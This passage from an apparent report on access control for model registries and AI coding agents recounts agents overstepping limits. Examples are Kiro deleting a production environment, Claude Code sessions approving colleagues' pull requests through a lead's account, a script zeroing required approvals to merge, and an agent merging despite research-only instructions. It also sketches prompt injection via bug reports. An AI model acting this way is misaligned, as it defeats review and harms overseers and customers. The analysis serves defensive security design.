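The last row means that anyone with the right to reject a version can also cause an earlier one to be deployed. If the billing team used these templates and someone rejected version 14 after its release, customers would get version 13 again. That is a sensible emergency measure, but it would also let a thief who had only the right to reject bring back an old version with a known flaw. The team should withdraw approval from old versions it no longer wants to run.

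The templates alone don't prevent the party that registers a version from also approving it. In AWS's instructions, whoever registers a version sets its first status to pending. A pipeline step can also change the status automatically after an evaluation. This suits low-risk models, but if the training job runs that step, the job approves its own work. To prevent this, the billing team would have to deny the training job permission to register a version as approved or to change the status later.

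AWS supports this with permission policies that refer to a model's stage, such as development or production. A sample policy in AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* lets data scientists mark a model as approved for development. A team could reserve the production stage for the release manager. An AWS design republished in HKU SPACE's *Build an Amazon SageMaker Model Registry approval and promotion workflow* adds human approval by emailing the approver a link. The approver must log in and belong to a designated group.

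Deployment follows approval only if the team has connected the two. AWS describes a rule that starts the deployment when a model is approved. If the team has no such rule and engineers copy models to the servers by hand, the approval status does not stop them from deploying a rejected model.

Even a well-connected status field refers to a registry entry, not to the contents of the file, so approval works best together with signing. The registry can store the hash from the signed manifest with each approval, and the deployment software can check the file against that hash before loading it.

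### Roles and tokens on Hugging Face

Hugging Face handles permissions more like a site for source code. Its documentation describes four roles for members of an organisation:

- *Read* members can see the organisation's repositories, including private ones.
- *Contributors* can also create repositories, and change only the ones they created.
- *Write* members can change, rename or delete any of the organisation's repositories.
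- *Admins* can also manage members and settings.

The contributor role suits a new engineer, who can publish experiments but cannot overwrite the company's main model. But none of the roles separates creating a version from releasing it. People who download a model normally get the latest revision of its main branch, so any member who can write to that branch can change what they receive. Members can propose changes for a colleague to merge, but those with the write role don't have to. Customers can protect themselves by requesting a fixed revision by its identifier instead of the branch.

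Programs use access tokens. A read or write token covers every repository its creator can access, whereas a *fine-grained* token can cover a single repository. If the billing team kept its adapters on the site, the training job should have a fine-grained token for the adapter repository alone. Someone who stole the token could then replace the adapter but not the base weights or the datasets. It would still be a bearer token, so anyone holding it could publish without approval. The team could reduce the harm by having the training job upload to a staging repository and the release manager copy approved versions from there.

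### System prompts and the Grok changes

A signature on the weights does not cover the system prompt. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes a model's identity, which a hash of the weights can represent, from a deployed agent's identity, which also depends on its prompt and tools. Two companies may run identical weights and get very different behaviour. A model card, which describes a model's training and intended use, does not prove that the deployed model is the one described.

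xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported two unauthorised changes to the prompts of its chatbot Grok within three months, even though prompts should be the easiest artefact to control because they are plain text that anyone can read.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed the change after users complained.

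On 14 May, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. It said that the change broke company policy and had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI announced that it would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, and have a team monitor its answers around the clock.

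The May case is the more instructive because xAI already had a review process, yet its servers accepted a prompt that had not been through it. xAI did not name the person or explain how they got round the review, so outsiders can't tell whether the new checks prevent the same bypass. Under the matrix, the engineer may update the billing assistant's prompt and the release manager may approve it. To enforce this, the serving software would have to refuse any prompt whose hash the release manager has not signed. An engineer with direct access to the servers could still switch off that check, so the team would need to restrict that access too.

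Publishing the system prompt lets outsiders do some of the reviewing, and outsiders had caught the February change. Publication works less well against an insider acting deliberately, because readers of the GitHub page have no proof that the servers use the same text.

Review also has to cover the text that reaches the model. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages for several hours, and xAI traced them to an update in the software around the bot that had unexpectedly reactivated old instructions. A reviewer who approved each piece of a prompt separately could easily miss this. One remedy, based on SLSA's rule on final revisions, is to approve the complete text after the software assembles it.

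### Who may reach the weights of frontier models

For the most capable models, theft is as great a worry as tampering, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Read access, which the billing team's matrix leaves out, therefore needs as much care as the right to approve. *NIST SP 800-218A*, the 2024 guidance by Booth and colleagues, recommends additional practices around weights in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures and authorisation by more than one party.

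Nevo, Lahav and colleagues offered a way to measure that risk in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. They define five security levels by the attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in a routine operation |
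| 5 | The same groups, making the theft a top priority |

"Securing AI Model Weights" recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. A separate list of controls from RAND includes role-based access, encryption and regular backups. A backup protects against sabotage and accidents but gives a thief another copy to steal, so it needs the same protection as the original.

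Some developers have published rules that draw on such levels. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended a RAND level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two parties had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable model. It also said that its security standard at the time did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders. RAND would expect a developer to resist such insiders from level 3. Two-party authorisation should still make an insider's task harder, since one employee would have to deceive or recruit another.

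OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists approval by several parties, multi-factor login and detailed logs among the protections for unreleased weights. Only authorised staff can reach model parameters through internal tools, and OpenAI limits the speed of that access, which would slow the copying of a very large file. The framework gives these controls as examples and does not specify how many people must approve a request or which jobs they hold, so an outsider could not build a permission matrix from it.

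The right to release a model is a separate matter. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This separates advice from approval, but the leaders who approve are also responsible for the company's revenue, the sort of conflict that SR 11-7 warned banks about. The 2026 framework also requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

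OpenAI has since moved some of these decisions earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Its reasoning is that a model may be dangerous before anyone proposes to release it. Someone would therefore have to approve an unfinished model whose weights are still changing, and a hash can identify only the saved copy they examined.

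On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitoring software can detect unsafe actions. Before release, it runs further tests and examines the alerts from employee use. OpenAI said it had held back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

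One of the new controls, a central system called Control Room, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Output from the most capable research models also stops if Control Room fails, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The review between stages is harder to assess, because how much it protects anyone depends on whether the reviewers can refuse a model that the leadership wants to release. A registry can enforce the review by blocking the copying of weights to employees' systems without a signed approval.

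## Giving AI agents accounts and delegated permissions, from 2025

The example team's coding agent has no rights over model artefacts, but it still needs a credential to read scripts, run tests and propose changes in the system that hosts the code. Companies have often given agents whichever credential was easiest to supply. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys and the rest let them use people's credentials.

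### Four ways for an agent to log in

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an engineer's token. The log then records the agent's actions as the engineer's, and the agent can do everything the engineer can, including updating the system prompt and the training configuration. If the team revokes the token because the agent is misbehaving, the engineer loses access too. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that running agents under a user's account on a laptop also encourages people to keep long-lived keys in local files.

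Alternatively, the agent can share a service account with other programs. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) imagines a purchasing agent whose team reuses an account with broad rights because it is short of time. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The account would also have the same attribution and revocation problems as the billing team's shared key.

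Giving the agent its own identity fixes most of these problems. The log records the agent's actions under its own name, an administrator can grant it only the rights it needs, and disabling it leaves everyone else working. But the log still may not show who set the task, and anyone who can give the agent a task can use all its rights.

Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and also presents evidence of the person it is working for.

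| Arrangement | Name in the log | Most the agent can do | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed token | The person | Whatever the person's token allows | Revoke the token, which also shuts out the person |
| Shared service account | The account | Whatever any program on the account needs | Change the credential in every program |
| Own identity | The agent | Whatever is on the agent's own list | Disable the agent |
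| Delegation | The person and the agent | Only what the organisation lets that pair do | Disable the agent or withdraw that person's grant |

Delegation does not suit an agent that runs on a schedule, because the agent is not acting for anyone. If the team named an engineer anyway, the log would show requests from that engineer that the engineer never made. Such an agent should use its own identity, preferably with fewer rights than it has when a person is involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that the same agent may need both delegated permissions and its own identity.

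### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would.

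Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed "user error", a misconfigured role, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company had already told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

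The accounts conflict more sharply over a second incident, an earlier disruption that employees said involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the disruption was purely internal, but outsiders can't check.

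Amazon and its employees largely agree on the facts of the December outage that matter for access control. The agent had the engineer's permissions, which were too broad. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, though it is harder to say whether one would have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither account includes any rates. A separate identity for Kiro, without permission to delete, would have prevented the deletion even with the engineer's role misconfigured.

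Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which addresses the lack of a second person's review. It did not say in its statement whether agents still get the operator's permissions.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

OAuth Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a standard in 2020, gives delegation a common format. For the coding agent, it could work like this:

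1. The engineer logs in and starts the agent on a task.
2. The software that runs the agent sends two tokens to the company's login server. The *subject token* identifies the engineer, and the *actor token* identifies the agent.
3. The same request names the service the agent wants to reach and the rights it wants there.
4. The server checks both tokens, applies the company's policy and returns a new token.
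5. The agent presents the new token to the code host, which can now see both names.

The agent's own token could come from a workload identity system such as SPIFFE. The engineer's token should be valid only at the login server, since otherwise the agent could skip the exchange and use it directly. In simplified form, the new token would contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss":   "billing-co-login",
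  "sub":   "engineer",
  "act":   { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "aud":   "code-host",
  "scope": "scripts:read tests:run scripts:propose",
  "iat":   "10:00",
  "exp":   "10:15"
}
```

The subject field, `sub`, identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor field, `act`, identifies the agent. The other fields give the issuer, the audience, the rights, and the times of issue and expiry. The standard also lets a server issue a token without an actor field, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the engineer. This is called impersonation in the standard, and South wants delegation to replace it.

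If the coding agent passes part of the job to a testing agent, a second exchange can put the testing agent in the actor field and nest the coding agent inside it. Under the standard, services should base their decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The nested names don't prove that each handover narrowed the rights. Otsuka and colleagues therefore judge that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that the central gap in accountability is the lack of a deployed standard for verifying longer chains. NIST lists one attempt to fill this gap, a specification called Transaction Tokens, which carries the details of an authorisation along the chain.

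The token's expiry time limits how quickly the team can cut the agent off. If an administrator disables the agent at 10.05, the token above still works until 10.15 unless the code host checks every request with the login server. It is also a bearer token, so a thief could use it for those ten minutes. NIST recommends an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties the token to a private key. The holder has to sign each request with that key, so a copied token is useless without it.

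### Rights that both parties hold

The login server still has to decide which rights to put in the token. A good default is to include only those that both parties already have. If *P* is the set of the person's rights and *A* the set of the agent's, the agent's effective rights are

*E* = *P* ∩ *A*.

The exchange standard leaves this decision to each organisation, so the team itself would have to configure the rule. Suppose the agent also helps the evaluation lead maintain the test software, and so is allowed to read the test questions. The engineer is not allowed to read them, because they could then leak into the training data.

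| Right | Engineer | Evaluation lead | Agent | Agent for engineer | Agent for evaluation lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read scripts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propose changes to scripts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read test questions | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Update training configuration | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Update threshold | No | Yes | No | No | No |

If the agent used only its own rights, the engineer could ask it for the test questions and get them, much as a Tymshare user reached the billing file through the compiler. The intersection prevents this. It also gives some protection against mistakes in the lists, because a right added to one list by accident has no effect unless it is on the other list too. AWS had no such protection because its agent had the engineer's rights, so the intersection would have been just as broad as the misconfigured role.

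The rule is harder to apply when several people share an agent, for instance in a chat channel, and South notes that no popular protocol supports this. If the evaluation lead asks a question there and the agent answers using the lead's rights, the engineer may see the test questions in the reply. The safe choice is to give the agent only the rights that everyone in the channel has, which in this example would let it read scripts and little else.

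The intersection also does not depend on the task. An engineer who asks the agent to correct one spelling mistake still gives it the right to propose changes to every script. Adding a third set, *T*, for the rights the task needs would make the rule *E* = *P* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can describe a single action in detail, such as a change to one named file. But someone or something has to work out *T* before the agent starts, which is often the hard part.

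### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab, which hosts source code and runs pipelines, already limits an agent to the intersection of its own permissions and those of the person using it. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a single token that combines a service account with the person who made the request. When a team enables a *flow* (an automated task that agents carry out) for a project, GitLab creates a service account for the flow and adds it to the project with the Developer role. Each time somebody runs the flow, it gets a one-time identity with that person's role or the Developer role, whichever is more restrictive. A flow run by a Maintainer, who outranks a Developer, therefore gets only a Developer's rights.

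Unlike the token in the OAuth example, this one belongs to the service account and has the person's identifier in its scope. An investigator can still find both identities in it. In the visible record, GitLab shows the service account as the creator of a commit (a saved change) but attributes the request to merge it to the person, for reasons related to approval.

In GitLab, an agent can reach projects other than the task's own. A flow has access to any project that the user can access and that its service account has joined, even if the user has never run the flow there. If a team adds the account to twenty projects for convenience, each run has potential access to all twenty. Pipeline jobs that the flow triggers use a separate token with narrower permissions.

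Composite identity covers flows and agents that run on GitLab's *runners*, the machines that carry out pipeline jobs, but not GitLab's agentic chat on the website or in a developer's editor. Developers probably do much of their work with agents in those two places, so a company can't assume that every agent action on GitLab has both identities attached.

### Actions nobody could list beforehand

A team can work out which rights a training job needs by reading its script, but a coding agent has no such script because it chooses its steps as it goes. South traces part of the difficulty to how people give instructions. Clicking a button labelled "delete" gives clear consent to one action, but when someone forwards a long email thread and asks the agent to sort it out, the agent has to infer what they permit.

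The number of actions agents can take has also grown. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools took actions. NIST warns that even an agent with narrow rights may exploit a vulnerability, or find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access.

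Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that individually permitted steps can add up to something nobody approved. Suppose the billing team lets its agent read raw customer conversations to test the cleaning script, and comment on public bug reports about the open-source tools the script uses. Each permission is reasonable, but if the agent illustrates a bug with a real conversation, it publishes a customer's complaint without exceeding either permission.

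Dynamic separation of duty could prevent this by blocking the use of both rights in one session, but the team would have to identify the pair first. An agent with 20 rights has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, most of them harmless. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combinations, and enforcement while the agent is running, among the main unresolved gaps.

The agent could instead ask a person each time it needs a new permission, but people stop reading frequent requests. NIST compares this to an attack in which someone with a stolen password sends the victim login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. One proposal is for the agent to submit a plan, which NIST likens to a flight plan, so that a person makes one decision about the whole task. The login server could then issue tokens only for the steps in the plan. This would work best for routine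 jobs, since an agent investigating an unfamiliar bug may have to revise its plan after the first test.

### Prompt injection as an authorization problem

In the example of the published complaint, the agent made an innocent mistake. A stranger could cause the same result deliberately by filing a bug report that asks for a real conversation "to reproduce the fault". If the agent complies, every access check passes because its token is valid and has the right subject, actor and scope, even though the engineer never asked it to share a conversation with a stranger.

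Surapani and colleagues treat this kind of prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization and as a variant of Hardy's confused deputy. They separate two records that are easy to confuse. One traces authority from the person through the agent to the tool, and the other traces information, including where each piece of text came from. The stranger appears only in the second record, as the source of text that directs how the agent uses the engineer's authority. A delegation token contains only the first record, so it cannot show that this has happened.

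They therefore want the system to decide at each tool call whether to allow it, using both records. A program between the agent and its tools would check who authorised the action and whether the text that prompted it was allowed to trigger such an action. The billing team might set a rule that once the agent has read anything written outside the company, it may not open customer conversations for the rest of the session. The program could enforce this rule without judging whether the text was malicious.

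Such a rule is crude because a language model combines everything it has read, and nobody can reliably tell which sentence led to which action, so the program must treat every later step as suspect. An agent that fixes bugs reported by strangers would spend most of its time under the restriction. That is probably acceptable here, since most tests could use invented conversations, but an agent that answers customers' emails has to combine outside text with private records all day.

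SpruceID (2026), a company that responded to NIST's request for comments, proposes issuing an agent's identity and its capabilities together, so that the agent's powers are limited from the start. An attacker who redirects the agent can then use only those capabilities. To do anything more, the agent would have to send a request to a human or another authorised agent, written so that someone who has not followed the task can understand it. However, a redirected agent can write a persuasive request, so the approver should also see the exact action and the outside text that preceded it. If the approver is another agent, the same text might mislead it too.

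### What an agent's identity record should contain

A workload identity proves that a particular process is running, but not what it will do next. An ordinary program's code gives a fair idea of what it will do, but a team can replace an agent's model, edit its prompt and add tools without changing the account name, `coding-agent`. Otsuka and colleagues list workload identity separately from the identities of the model and the configured agent, and count a delegated grant as a fourth kind of identity.

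Proposals for what to record overlap a good deal. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the user or system that operates it. Bradshaw adds a named sponsor, a limited mandate, a stated level of autonomy and evidence that can withstand an incident review. Enterprise Security Tech quotes a similar view, that "every agent should have a human owner" who signs off on what it may do. For the coding agent, a record might look like this:

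```
agent           coding-agent
owner           head of team
purpose         write and test scripts and test software
rights          read scripts, read test questions,
                run tests, propose changes to scripts
running alone   read scripts, run tests
model           supplier's version of 1 August
system prompt   5d2e
tools           list 90bb
review by       30 September
```

The person, the task and the expiry time belong in the token, because they change with every job. In their 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or depend on the task. One answer is that some of it can be fixed and some can depend on the task.

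The model entry does not always identify the exact model. A team that runs its own weights can record their hash, but most teams rent a model from a supplier and can record only a version name. They have to trust the supplier not to change the model while keeping the same name. The same problem applies to tools run by other companies.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) goes further and argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence that it behaves safely, and that agents should be certified before they act in sensitive settings. Test results would help whoever grants the rights, but they apply only to the combination of model, prompt and tools that was tested. A certificate that stayed valid after any of these changed could be worse than none, because people would rely on it.

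### When a change needs fresh authorization

Booth and colleagues also ask whether access policies could adapt when an agent gains new tools, and how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it from several places. No settled practice exists, but the billing team could start with something like this:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The token expires during a task | New exchange, with no human decision |
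| A different person starts the agent | New exchange, using that person's rights |
| The agent loses a tool | Update the record |
| The agent gains a tool | The owner approves it, as for any new permission |
| The model or system prompt changes | Repeat the agent's tests, then the owner approves the new entry |
| The owner or purpose changes | Reconsider the whole record |

The login server can enforce these rules by refusing an exchange when the running agent does not match its record. The server needs trustworthy evidence, because an altered agent could report the old hashes. If the prompt and the tool list are inside the agent's container image, SPIRE's check of the image covers them too.

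The number of approvals depends on how often the agent changes. If the supplier updates the model monthly and the team edits the prompt weekly, one agent needs 12 + 52 = 64 approvals a year, and ten agents need 640. For a coding agent, whose proposals a person reviews anyway, repeating the tests automatically may be enough for small edits to the prompt. The owner's time is better used reviewing new tools, which add to what the agent can do.

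Some agents keep notes between sessions. This memory fits none of the rows, because a hash of the notes would change after every task. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that memory can expose an agent to injected instructions and let privileges build up across sessions. The team could clear the notes whenever the agent starts working for a different person, or treat them like any other text from outside.

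### The NIST project

Booth and colleagues wrote their February 2026 draft for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. They proposed a project on how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents inside organisations, excluding agents from untrusted outside sources. The three possible use cases are agents that help office staff, agents that work on security, and software development and deployment. The last would examine how to handle rights and authorization in automated deployment pipelines that use AI agents.

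The draft lists two less familiar standards besides OAuth, OpenID Connect, MCP and SPIFFE. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management automates the creation and removal of accounts, which could help a company delete an agent's access everywhere when it retires the agent. Next Generation Access Control represents users, objects and policies as a graph, and can change permissions in response to events. That might suit the rule about outside text, since permissions could change when an agent reads a stranger's bug report.

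The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April, and the paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of Galluzzo's conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's August post draws on those responses. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. The project is also due to apply NIST's guidance on protecting tokens, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on that subject in September.

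The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's web page for it, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives the status as "Soliciting Comments" and still describes the project as a potential one. NCCoE has released a summary of the responses through an online resource hub and now takes feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. It still intends to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but a team that needs to decide this year will have to do so without it.

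The "SI" in the page's title stands for "Super Intelligence", the term President Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "AI" on 29 September 2026. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The NCCoE page contains both terms because the February paper keeps its original title, so it helps to search for the project using both.

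### Existing standards or a new class of principal

NIST holds that established standards and practices are the foundation for agents too, but accepts that the standards will have to evolve. South largely agrees for simple cases, and says existing OAuth methods work well when the agent and the services it uses belong to one organisation and the person is present. These methods may fall short when an agent works across organisations, runs unattended for a long time or serves several people at once. Kurtz and Krawiecka say the underlying failure is that companies do not apply to machines the discipline they already apply to people.

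Others want to design systems for agents from scratch. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems built for humans can't be adapted to agents by "relaxing or extending" them. They point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of it, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that an agent has no legal standing. Aegis Labs (2026) told NCCoE that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from humans and service accounts, and need their own authorization model. Aegis based its response on its own specification, so it has an interest in the answer. A reader commenting on NIST's August post argued that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access.

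That is also true of people. A bank clerk's login does not guarantee honest use of the payment system, and the clerk may misread an instruction or believe a fraudulent email. Banks manage these risks with limits, second approvals and the threat of dismissal. An agent can be subject to limits and second approvals, but it can't be dismissed. That is the best argument for requiring a human owner, but it doesn't call for a new class of principal.

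The fact that agents can be copied is a better reason for change. If a thousand instances of the coding agent run at once under one name, the log cannot show which one deleted a file. However, workload identities can already distinguish the instances, and a token could name the instance as its actor. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for identifying workloads and OAuth as partly adequate.

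A new class might still be useful as a label, although an extra field in an existing token could also show whether the actor was an AI agent. Either would let a registry refuse all approvals from agents with one rule. The case for new designs is strongest where agents pass work to agents in other companies, because no common login server can check the whole chain. The billing team works within one company, with one login server and usually one handover, so it could build everything it needs from existing standards.

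## Who may approve what an agent has made

Suppose the engineer asks the coding agent to make the cleaning script strip phone numbers from customers' conversations. The agent writes the change and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code. The engineer glances at it and approves it. The code host records the agent's account as the author and the engineer's as the approver, so the change passes a rule that nobody may approve their own work. But the only person who has judged the change is the one who asked for it. A dishonest engineer, or a thief with the engineer's password, could get any change to the script approved this way.

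### Who counts as the author

GitLab treats the person who started the agent as the author, reasoning that telling an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it yourself. It also says that people typically can't approve their own changes for release under SOC 2 (a standard for auditing companies that handle customers' data), SOX (a US law on financial reporting), ISO 27001 (an international standard for information security) and FedRAMP (the US government's approval scheme for cloud services).

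SOC 2 probably does not require review by two people. According to *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), the SOC 2 criterion on changes requires only that a company authorise, test and approve them in a controlled way. A company can choose to offer a second person's approval as one kind of evidence.

GitHub records its own agent, Copilot, as the author of a Copilot pull request, but does not count the requester's approval. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that your approval of a Copilot pull request does not count towards the number a project requires, and that another reviewer must approve it. An earlier version stated more clearly that this applies to the person who asked Copilot for the change.

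Both rules depend on the host identifying who made the request. If the billing team's project requires one approval from someone other than the author, the outcome depends on how the agent submits its work.

| How the agent submits the change | Author on record | Does the engineer's approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| As a GitLab flow | Engineer | No |
| As GitHub Copilot | Copilot | No |
| Through the engineer's own account | Engineer | No |
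| Through its own account, with no record of who asked | Agent | Yes |

The last row is awkward, because giving an agent its own account is otherwise good practice. A delegation token that names the engineer would solve the problem if the host rejected that engineer's approvals.

Treating the person who prompts for a change as its author works well for deciding who may not approve it, but less well for deciding who has seen the code. An engineer who types a change has read every line, whereas one who prompts an agent for it may have read none, so the colleague who approves it may be the only person who has seen it. Under a stricter reading of SLSA's two-party rule, the agent counts as the uploader, and the engineer can be one of the two reviewers but has to read the final version.

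Contributors to the Linux kernel add a Signed-off-by line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally make the certification, and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. This makes one person accountable but does not provide a second reviewer, who has to come from the kernel's ordinary review process.

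The Linux kernel's rules on whether to label such work have also changed. Contributors were asked to name the model that helped them until Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names were free advertising and gave readers little information. The September 2026 rules still included the shorter label, but the current text omits it.

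### Seventy-one approvals at a London start-up

Barring the requester from approving a change does not help if an agent approves it through a colleague's account. This happened at Bashi AI, a three-engineer company that makes credit-analysis software. Manji, its technical lead, ran many parallel sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a personal GitHub account. One of those sessions reviewed and approved colleagues' pull requests.

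Manji examined all 786 pull requests merged into the company's product between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and matched GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. From 3 October GitHub enforced approval by someone other than the author. Excluding routine bot updates, all 263 merges into the main branch after that date complied. In 71 of them (27 per cent), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change itself was marked as involving an agent. GitHub recorded each of these as the work of two people.

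A person may still have decided some of the 71 approvals. Manji made some decisions and had a session pass them on, left others to the session, and kept no record of which was which. Agents also helped with the other 192 approvals. One of the two engineers who gave them said that review agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked the findings and decided what to post.

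Manji's account also had administrator rights, and the agents used them. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. In August an agent merged two pull requests, although its written instructions were to research and report, and to take no action.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and requiring approval from a code owner, someone listed in a repository file as responsible for that part of the code. Separate accounts are not enough, because a GitHub account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. The list of code owners should therefore contain only people, and only people should be able to change the protection settings. Anthropic gives similar advice in a training course and adds that agents should not have access to code owners' credentials. Bashi AI had not adopted the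 arrangement when Manji finished writing.

The evidence comes from one small company, where Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and managed the two engineers who answered questions. Transcripts existed only for Manji's own machine. But one example is enough to support the main finding, because GitHub's records looked the same whether a person or an agent had decided. The figures on shared keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite suggest that many companies could not tell who had decided either, though they do not show how often agents use those keys to approve anything.

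### Review in public repositories

Researchers have better numbers for open-source projects, many of them from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests, all in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review on 61.4 per cent and only agents' reviews on 22.7 per cent, while people visibly took part in the remaining 15.9 per cent.

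The comparison with people's own pull requests makes this look less alarming. Duma and colleagues also compared the two kinds within the same projects:

| Visible review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people and agents | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in about 30 per cent of cases in both columns. But on agents' pull requests, 26 per cent of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 per cent on people's pull requests. The participation figures can mislead because they leave out anyone who reads a change carefully and approves it without comment, but include anyone who types "lgtm" (looks good to me) without reading it.

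Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 completed pull requests in AIDev, mostly from April to September 2025. With three tools, Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents began at least 96 per cent of the work but authorised the merge of fewer than 0.1 per cent of the pull requests. Chung and Hassan identified agents by account type and name, so an agent using a person's login counts as a person. At Bashi AI, agents issued at least 262 of the 317 merges under Manji's account in the last three weeks of the study, all of which this method would have attributed to a human.

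*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often requesters approve the work they asked for. Among the merged pull requests it covers, the submitter also merged 77.5 per cent of the agents' and 57.6 per cent of the people's. However, merging is not the same as approving, and a colleague may have reviewed the change first. AIDev cannot settle the question because it does not separate agents that acted on their own from those that a person invoked, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes.

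*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that people who know the code less well get more scrutiny when they submit human work, but that about 80 per cent of merged AI-assisted pull requests from people who did not own the code had no explicit review. The study inferred ownership from usernames and did not link different usernames belonging to the same person, so some of these contributors may have been owners.

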